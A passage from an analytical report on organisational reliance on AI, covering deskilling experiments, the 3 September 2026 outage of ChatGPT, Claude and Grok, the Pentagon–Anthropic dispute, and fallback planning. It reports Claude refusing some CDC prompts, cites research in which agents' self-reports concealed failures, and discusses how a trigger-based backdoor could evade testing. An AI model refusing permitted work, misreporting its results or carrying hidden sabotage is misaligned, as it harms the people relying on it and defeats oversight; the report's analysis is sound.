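The skip button makes it possible to roughly separate motivation from ability. If the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, the gap would have shrunk by 9 of 17 points in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the reading test. So giving up explains at most about half the difference, and probably less, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest. The rest came from wrong answers, some of which may also reflect low effort, since people can guess instead of skipping.

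Lost skill is an unlikely explanation here, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. But the control group had just worked through a dozen problems alone, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, and people get better at fractions with practice. Part of the gap may therefore be improvement that the AI group missed, which is a small case of not acquiring a skill rather than losing one.

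The shock of losing the assistant may explain another part. In the second experiment the control group also had a sidebar that vanished before the final problems, so both groups saw the screen change. But that sidebar held only solutions to three problems the participants had already finished, so they didn't need it, while the AI group lost a tool it had been using. Nobody can tell whether the AI group would have caught up by the tenth problem, or by the next day, because the test had only three problems and came immediately after the loss.

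How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group. This suggests that an assistant that gives hints might do less damage, but the participants chose for themselves how to use it.

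The people who did not use the assistant show how misleading that choice can be. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had used AI. The only likely reason is that the people who ignored the assistant were confident solvers. By the same logic, people who asked it for answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the beginning, but nearly anyone who knows fractions can solve those, so they were a poor test of who would cope with the hard ones.

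### From minutes to years of practice

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people gave up more often. Quick answers may change people's idea of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. And people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. If either is right, the effect could build up over months of daily use. It could also wear off as people get used to switching between aided and unaided work. The researchers tested neither possibility and say the question is open.

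Motivation is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and professional work. The participants earned about three dollars whatever they answered, and skipping a problem hurt no one. A doctor in the middle of an examination or an operator with a plant to control has much stronger reasons to keep going. Such professionals have also practised their skills far more than most adults have practised arithmetic. The experiments therefore probably overstate how readily professionals would give up. They also provide almost no evidence of how much professionals would have forgotten, because ten minutes of help with fractions cannot erode a skill the way ten years without practice can.

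A study could answer both questions by randomly assigning professionals to work with or without AI for months, then testing them unaided at intervals, both with and without warning, and again a week later. Budzyń and colleagues called for a similar design, a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works both with and without AI.

The chatbot experiments do come close to a real outage in one respect, their timing. They measured performance on the first three problems after the assistant was removed, whereas the Norwegian doctors had months to readjust to unaided work and the accountants could relearn theirs at a desk. When a hospital loses its AI mid-shift, the first few patients are most at risk, and neither colonoscopy study reported results for those patients separately.

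## The September 2026 outage of three AI services

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed for many of their users at the same time. The three companies, including SpaceXAI (still often called xAI), reported trouble within about 80 minutes of one another, and their services had recovered by shortly after 10 a.m. Pacific time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

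This was an announced loss, because users got error messages or could not log in. The obvious fallback when one chatbot fails is another, but the most popular alternatives were also failing that morning.

### The morning of 3 September

The companies posted updates on their status pages as they worked, and monitoring sites kept copies. The Claude times below come from IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI opened two overlapping incident records under the same name. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) covers the first, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) covers the second.

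| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic starts investigating errors in Claude |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 7:43 | OpenAI starts investigating errors in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opens its second record |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix for the first incident |
| 8:25 | Anthropic reports that only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have errors |
| 8:50 | OpenAI applies a fix for the second incident |
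| 9:16 | Claude has fully recovered |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its second record |
| About 10:05 | Grok has recovered |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes. That matches the time from OpenAI's first report at 7:43 to Claude's recovery at 9:16. The figure is best read as an upper limit, since a company can keep an incident open after most users regain service. For users willing to switch to a different Claude model, the triple outage lasted at most 42 minutes.

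The failures affected many parts of each service. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* lists four affected parts of Codex and 15 of ChatGPT, including login, search and voice mode. Claude had errors on its website, in its coding tool and in its API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model. Grok failed on the web, on phones and inside the social network X. After the fix, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again.

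### What connected the failures

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation, saying that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had had an outage. It apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners". According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), the company did not name those partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis, though Musk promised corrective action.

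Anthropic is one of the companies that rent computing capacity from Musk. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes a multi-billion-dollar deal, reported in May, for all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic blamed its own outage on "an infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier.

The Memphis outage may have brought down Claude, but these facts do not prove it. The timing supports this explanation, because Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. However, Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Claude often fails for reasons unrelated to Memphis. According to IsDown's AI-generated summary, Claude's users received "overloaded" errors on 3 September. Those errors would fit a sudden loss of computing capacity, but *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), another IsDown record, describes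 the same errors in an outage of about 3.4 hours on 24 August.

Most Claude models had also recovered by 8:25, while Grok stayed down for more than an hour and a half after that. Anthropic may have moved its work to other data centres, or its problem may have been unrelated. Memphis probably contributed to Claude's outage, but neither company has confirmed it.

OpenAI's failure is harder to connect to Memphis. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error for keeping some users out of ChatGPT and Codex. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. A partial precedent came in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning.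 Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributes Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests but does not establish where the extra requests came from.

But a routing error can overload a service without any new users. OpenAI attributed a different outage to a change in its internal routing that sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. The change disrupted ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes, and engineers fixed the problem by reversing it. A rush of users on 3 September could still have made a similar error worse by using up spare capacity. The users on X were guessing, but OpenAI has the traffic figures that would settle this.

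A failure at a shared supplier could also connect the three outages. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. The most obvious suppliers are therefore unlikely causes, but AI companies depend on many others. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then disrupted it again. A customer who had bought a second AI service could not easily have found out whether it used the same provider.

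CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies identified no common cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without an explanation of the cause, businesses cannot judge how concentrated their risk is or how likely it is to recur. A business needs this information when it buys a backup service.

### More bad days, or more people reporting them

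The network-measurement company Ookla has tried to count how often AI services fail, using reports that people submit to its website Downdetector. It examined 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, covering four AI services and two cloud providers. It found 6 major disruption days for the AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, 2026).

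Ookla counted a major disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its normal daily number of reports. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, so it crossed the threshold on 43% of the days in the quarter. Google's Gemini had seven, Microsoft Copilot had three and ChatGPT had two. The total adds up days for separate services, so it doesn't show that AI users in general had trouble on more than half the days in the quarter.

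Whether a day counts as a disruption day depends on how many reports a service gets, not on how long it is down. A 20-minute failure at noon on a Tuesday may cross the threshold when a five-hour failure overnight does not. The threshold also depends on how many reports are normal, so a service that usually gets 20 a day needs only 201 to qualify, while one that usually gets 2,000 needs more than 20,000. This may partly explain why ChatGPT had so few major disruption days. If a service gains users quickly, the same fault will produce more reports than it did a year earlier, so an increase from 6 to 51 could partly reflect growth. How much depends on whether Ookla updated the number of reports it treated as normal as the services grew.

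The number of reports also depends on where people submit them. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide on 3 September, its highest count for a ChatGPT outage in over a year. Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 reports an hour for the second of OpenAI's two incidents, and its record lists the severity as "minor".

Incident durations are closer to what a business needs to know. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) counts 90 incidents between 27 January and 7 October, totalling 39 hours and 21 minutes, or about 0.65% of the time. Even that overstates the downtime for most users. The most recent incident, for example, lasted almost ten hours but only prevented people from starting a certain kind of new conversation in the latest desktop app.

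These crude figures help show how surprising the coincidence on 3 September was. If Claude has one outage on 43% of days, starting at a random moment, the chance that it starts within ten minutes before or after a given Grok outage is 0.43 × 20/1,440, or 0.6%. If all of Claude's outages fell within the same eight hours of the day as Grok's, the chance would rise to about 2%. Such coincidences do happen when services fail dozens of times a year, but a shared cause is more likely.

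The same reasoning is less conclusive for OpenAI. At Pingoru's rate of about one OpenAI incident every three days, there is roughly a 4% chance that one will begin during a Claude outage as long as this one, which lasted 170 minutes. An overlap this bad should be rarer, because most OpenAI incidents are much smaller than the one on 3 September, but it could easily have been a coincidence.

### How much a shared weakness costs

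Buying a second AI service looks like cheap protection if one assumes that the two fail independently. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and a business can switch between them instantly. It then loses AI only when both are down, which happens

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or 0.01%. That comes to about 0.9 hours a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from events that disable both, such as a failure at a data centre they share. These common-cause failures take up 0.1% of the time. The other 0.9% of each service's downtime is still independent, so both are down

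0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

of the time, or about 0.108%. That is 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long. The second service is still well worth having, since it removes almost 80 of the 88 hours, but it protects the business far less than the first calculation suggests.

Shared events account for nearly all of the 9.5 hours. If both companies halved their independent failures, the business would save only about half an hour a year. Adding a third service with the same shared weakness would save less than an hour. Halving the shared events would save more than four hours, but the business can't do that itself and may not know what they are.

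Failures can also coincide without a shared cause if both services tend to fail at busy times. If all the downtime in the independent case fell within the same eight working hours of each day, each service would be down 3% of the time during those hours, and both would be down at once 0.09% of the time. Over a year, they would be down together for 2.6 hours instead of 0.9.

Users who switch services at the same time can make things worse still. Suppose two equally large services each normally use 60% of their capacity. When one fails and two thirds of its users move to the other, the second service reaches its limit. People and programs that resend failed requests then overload it. If this happened during one fifth of the time when either service was down alone, both would be down for an additional 0.36% of the time. Together with the shared failures, both would be down for about 41 hours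 a year, and the second service would have lost almost half its value as a backup.

The 41-hour figure is based on invented rates, since nobody outside the companies knows how many users switch or how much spare capacity each service keeps. But a single business testing its backup would never discover the problem, because its own traffic is too small to overload it, and the backup would fail only when thousands of other businesses needed it too.

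If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, their outages should overlap for about 53 minutes (0.9 hours) a year. Claude's and ChatGPT's outages overlapped for up to 93 minutes on 3 September 2026 alone. One morning is too little evidence to estimate a rate, but it gives some reason to doubt the 53-minute figure.

### What users could do that morning

A business that used Claude with ChatGPT as its backup could have kept working for the first 77 of the 170 minutes that Claude was having problems, a little under half the outage, if it could switch at once. Grok would not have helped as a backup, because it failed within minutes of Claude and recovered later.

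Switching to another service immediately requires preparation. Ticong points out that software written for one company's API needs a backup route set up in advance, or it may stay down until engineers reroute it. The second service may also lack the right permissions or the background documents that staff had given the first. Ticong suggests that businesses test this by temporarily removing their main model and checking whether employees can finish the same task without requesting access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer.

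A company that tried to switch to Gemini without preparing in advance could have failed. Gemini users reported errors that morning, though Google did not confirm a general outage. Google did acknowledge a problem with newly created API keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect. Existing customers could presumably keep using their old keys, but a company that tried to sign up for Gemini because Claude was down would have needed a new one.

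Users of some products give little thought to the AI models those products depend on. Cursor, a coding tool, offers models from several companies, but this did not fully protect it on 3 September, when it had problems and blamed them on the trouble at Grok and Claude. During an OpenAI outage, dbt, whose software prepares data for analysis, similarly told customers that OpenAI had caused its problems. A business that uses one AI service directly and its intended backup through another product may therefore have less protection than its list of suppliers suggests.

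A backup that responds may also be worse at the job. Staff who know what mistakes Claude tends to make on their documents may not know ChatGPT's, and a prompt refined over months for one model can work less well on another. An outage is obvious, but staff may not notice worse answers if they are equally fluent. This hardly matters for drafting emails. But a backup used for medical or military judgements needs testing on the same cases as the main model, and some operations would do better to stop using AI until the main model returns.

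It is unclear how much work people lost on 3 September. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* covers an earlier Claude outage, on 24 February, when the startup founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%. He added that he had not typed a line of code in two months. Others wrote that they could not proceed without Claude. One said they felt they were forgetting how to code, and another told everyone to adapt. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post during an outage, and those who carried on working had less reason to post. They are also weak evidence that anyone has lost the skill of working unaided, which is hard to establish even for doctors whose results are on record.

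Outages could provide better evidence, because they arrive without warning and affect some workers but not others. A researcher could compare how much code Claude users and ChatGPT users complete in the hours before, during and after one service fails. The outage on 24 August would be more useful than the one on 3 September, when most of the comparison group also lost its AI. Counting completed code would miss people who postponed a task and caught up in the afternoon, so the study would need to follow workers for at least a few days.

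Businesses can catch up later because these outages are short. Most office work can wait three hours, though a customer service desk that answers through AI cannot. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 lasted roughly 18 days, about 150 times as long as Claude's outage on 3 September and 11 times as long as all the OpenAI incidents in Pingoru's tally combined. Almost no business could postpone work for that long. A second provider is much more useful over 18 days than over three hours, because there is time to open accounts, rewrite prompts and test the new model. Businesses that prepare only for long losses can therefore still be helpless for a morning. Work that cannot wait even that long needs people and offline procedures ready before the outage starts.

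## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who could disable Claude

On 27 February 2026, six months before the AI outages of 3 September, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although it was still working. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave its offices 180 days to remove it. The department's main stated reason was that Anthropic might switch Claude off, or change how it behaved, during a military operation.

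The Pentagon withdrew Claude to guard against a failure that Anthropic might cause. Two federal courts have since examined the Pentagon's reasons and reached opposite results. Most of what is public about how Claude runs on military systems comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

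### What Claude did for the military

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, which it uses through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The government did not dispute any of this in court.

Claude's day-to-day use is less clear. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but that shows only what the military was permitted to do. In an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). That phrase could cover anything from drafting a supply report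 to choosing a target.

The best evidence that the military used Claude in a particular operation comes from a dispute about that operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a military software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the department that the company had no objection. Both sides therefore seem to accept that the military used Claude in that operation, but Lin's order does not identify the operation or Claude's task.

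None of this shows that any commander depended on Claude for a critical judgement, though indirect evidence suggests that some may have. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and he kept it for up to six months after declaring Anthropic a security risk. Large organisations are slow to remove any software, but the department would have had less reason to wait if it could easily do without Claude.

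### Two forbidden uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

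On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump and Hegseth announced their bans the next day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Lin considered the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, since a customer has the most to fear from a supplier it cannot replace. But her objection is sound if the danger is sabotage, because it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military.

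The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

### How the Pentagon's copy of Claude runs

Anthropic replied that it has no access to Claude once the military is using it. The company's chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work, described the arrangement in written declarations.

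Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Before anyone can use it in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its answers. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with how people respond. Anthropic responds to their questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

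Once installed, the model does not change through use, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To provide an updated version, the company has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests before it replaces the old one. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's built-in monitor gives them, and the monitor cannot intervene.

Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore terms in a contract. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have seen it directly or stopped the model.

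This account has strong support for a disputed technical claim in a lawsuit, even though it comes from Anthropic's own staff, who had an obvious interest in giving it. The Pentagon runs the systems in question and was in a good position to contradict them, but it offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing.

The static design rules out the drift that Michael described, but the model can still become less reliable without any visible sign. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its knowledge goes out of date as an enemy changes its equipment or tactics. Patriot's software had not changed when it classified a Tornado as a missile.

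The dispute could have left the military without a working Claude in four ways, and evidence about one of them is of little use in judging the others.

| Route | Who acts | What Claude's users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during use | Anthropic | Claude stops in the middle of a task |
| Alteration before delivery | Anthropic | Nothing, if the change is well hidden |
| Refusal to supply the next model | Anthropic | Nothing at first, then a growing gap between Claude and newer models |
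| Removal ordered by the customer | The government | An order to stop, effective immediately or after some months |

### Shutdown during use

During the lawsuit, the government dropped its claim about remote shutdown. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin took this as a concession that the fear had been unfounded.

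That is good evidence that Anthropic has no off switch, but Claude could still stop running because it depends on other companies' computers and software. A cloud provider could have an outage, or a contractor that has agreed to Anthropic's usage policy might block a disputed use to avoid breaching its contract.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. An officer with a minute to decide could not wait for an answer, but nothing in the software would have made the officer wait. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

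Claude can also refuse a task without any action by Anthropic at the time. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to correct this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Such refusals come from training or built-in safeguards, so even a static model can refuse during an operation. Testing can find many of these refusals in advance, but only for the kinds of request the testers try.

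### Alteration before delivery

After dropping their argument about remote shutdown, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to fail at work the company disapproved of. Such a model would be compromised, possibly only for that work. Fortune (2026) reports that at a July hearing they described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them.

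Lin answered that the department does evaluate them in the scenarios where it intends to use them, and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found anything malicious.

Testers are much more likely to find a hidden fault if they know where to look. Suppose the fault affects one prompt in 10,000. A thousand random test prompts would have only about a 10% chance of exposing it, and it would take 30,000 to raise that to 95%. But if the testers suspect a particular subject, they might write 50 prompts about it. Even if the fault appears in just one in ten of those, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

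Anthropic had told the Pentagon which two uses it objected to, so the testers knew where to start. A capable saboteur could still make the fault appear only in response to something they would never think to try, such as a code word or a date. The medical language models that researchers poisoned passed the usual tests as well as clean ones did. Lin's confidence in the testing is reasonable for an obvious refusal, but less so for a carefully hidden change.

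However, any AI company could hide such a change, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government therefore based its case on Anthropic's motives, citing the company's public criticism, its refusal to accept the new terms and its executive's question about the operation. It had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with a model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would remove a supplier the Pentagon distrusts, but the new model would be just as hard to inspect.

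The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, which gives it one simple protection. If it distrusts the latest Claude, it can keep the version it has already tested, though it would miss any improvements.

### Refusal to supply the next model

Anthropic could also decline to provide new models. This is the easiest of the three routes for a vendor because it requires no access to military systems and no deception.

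Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic, and there is no evidence that the company threatened to abandon the military abruptly. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" supply Claude on the terms the Pentagon wanted. A customer that needs those terms has to expect Anthropic to refuse them for its next model too.

A refusal would do little harm at first, because the existing model would keep working for as long as the Pentagon had the right to use it. The harm would grow as newer models improved, and the government's conduct suggests that it takes this seriously. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's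 order indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it around the same time. An agency left with an older Claude could still do the work it was doing in February, but it would lack whatever advantages those agencies saw in Mythos.

Because the loss develops over months, a second supplier is a good remedy here.

### The removal order

Only the government's own order took Claude away from anyone. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", but many civilian agencies acted at once. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. Teams at the National Nuclear Security Administration were told to pause funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

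The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That exercise is far more useful if an organisation completes it before having to give up the system.

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September, and to add the ban to current and future contracts.

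Advance notice of losing an AI system matters most where staff can't handle the workload without it. Suppose an intelligence office receives 1,000 documents a day and its analysts can read 400 of them unaided. If the office loses Claude without notice and a replacement takes 60 days to approve, it builds up a backlog of 36,000 documents. If the office can then handle 1,200 documents a day with the replacement, the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and takes another 180 days to clear, by which time many of the documents will be useless. With 60 days' notice, the office could have the replacement approved before losing Claude and would have no backlog.

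Even the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude may be too short to replace it in secret work. The vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. If other suppliers' vetting takes as long, the Pentagon could meet its deadline only by choosing one that already had clearance or was close to getting it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon at about the time of the break.

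Lawsuits soon complicated the timetable. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the bans and one of two legal designations. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* then said that government employees and contractors were reportedly still using Claude.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. That is hard to reconcile with the government's argument to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The removal of Claude was apparently unfinished after the original deadline, since Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported on 25 September that the Pentagon could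 "continue to remove" it.

Private companies had to adapt too. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that the government's actions had thrown workflows "into disarray", and that their members did not know what the rules required if Claude had helped make a product they were selling. A contractor can stop using Claude in an afternoon, but could need far longer to find and replace everything it helped to write. The associations were arguing against the ban and had reason to stress the disruption it caused, but the confusion they described is plausible.

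Lin's order does not mention a formal extension of the 180 days, a named replacement for Claude on military systems, or any tasks that staff went back to doing by hand. The government also did not show that keeping Claude during five months of the injunction had caused any harm. There is no public measurement of how well anyone worked without Claude, even though a large organisation was ordered to give it up in wartime.

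### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The case before Lin concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other designation used section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain security law. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that law can take its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit.

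Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law required the Pentagon to consider milder measures, but there was no discussion of them in the record. Michael had also written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned the assessment to its intelligence under secretary. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

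The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to the Associated Press, he held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the opinion on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

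Neither of those fears depends on remote access. A developer can manipulate a model's design before delivery, and a model can stop unexpectedly because of restrictions it was trained to follow. The majority's reasoning can therefore still hold even though the claim about remote shutdown has failed, although the phrase "shutting down" makes the two easy to confuse.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This contradicts the quotation and would make little sense in a dissent, so the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

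The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 4713 covers manipulation by any person, whereas section 3252 requires an adversary. The judges also differed over how much evidence the government needs to support a prediction about security. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas and Rao seemed to consider the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company sufficient, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". By that standard, any supplier of a large AI model could be labelled a supply risk once the Pentagon stopped trusting the supplier.

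Both rulings apply for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November.

### The best case for each side

The government's strongest argument is that a commander who plans around an AI model has to know it will do any lawful task, including one nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having a secret off switch. Anthropic reserved the right to forbid some lawful uses, it trains the models, and no one can fully inspect them. If it began objecting to more uses during a war, the Pentagon might find out when it was least able to change suppliers. Thayer (2026) makes a version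 of this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, emphasising the operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that it gave the Pentagon the information a dependent customer needs. It named the two uses it would not support, explained that Claude might fail at them, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about two years and had granted the company a high security clearance. If it no longer accepted the restrictions, it could use its ordinary contracting powers to stop buying Claude, as Lin's ruling still allows.

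The restriction on autonomous weapons also affects safety. If Anthropic is right that Claude is not reliable enough to fight without human control, a model that performed every lawful task on demand would be more available to commanders but more dangerous to rely on. The Pentagon is entitled to reject that assessment and choose another supplier, but that supplier's model may not be reliable enough.

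The government's worry is a good reason to avoid relying on Anthropic alone for essential military work, but it hardly justifies abruptly cutting off civilian agencies' access to Claude. Many of those agencies had no part in combat. They lost a working system within hours or days, though the government had no evidence that Anthropic would ever have taken it from them.

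## Fallbacks that keep people effective

The US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would switch Claude off, and only then asked its staff what could replace it. An organisation with a fallback has already answered that question. A fallback is the people, procedures and tools that keep the work going while the main system is unavailable, and it has to get staff through five steps.

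| Step | Failures it helps with most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Silent degradation, compromise | Time spent checking, false alarms |
| Deciding who may stop using the system | Silent degradation, compromise | Needless stops |
| Recovering the picture | Announced loss, sudden withdrawal | Local copies to maintain and protect |
| Working at reduced capacity | All four, once the system is off | Spare staff and practice |
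| Returning safely | Announced loss, compromise | A longer spell at reduced capacity |

Money spent on a later step is wasted if people fail at an earlier one. The Royal Majesty carried a second receiver that worked throughout the voyage, but the ship's officers did not know they needed it.

### Noticing the failure

When a system degrades without announcing it, people need help to notice, and the simplest aid is a display that shows how old its data are. For example, an ambulance's position on a dispatcher's map might stop updating. After four minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, the ambulance could be 4 kilometres from where the map shows it, although its symbol looks the same. If the map shows the age of each position and greys out the symbol after a minute without an update, the dispatcher knows to phone the crew.

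The NRC, which regulates nuclear plants in the United States, reviewed automation that shifts work back and forth between people and machines. It notes that many studies have found displays show operators too little about what the automation is doing and how well. People detect failures better when the display makes the automation's behaviour easy to see. For an AI agent, this information should come from outside the agent, because Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' own reports concealed failures. Labels showing the age of data add some clutter and cause some false alarms, and they do nothing against an attacker who sends false data with a fresh time stamp.

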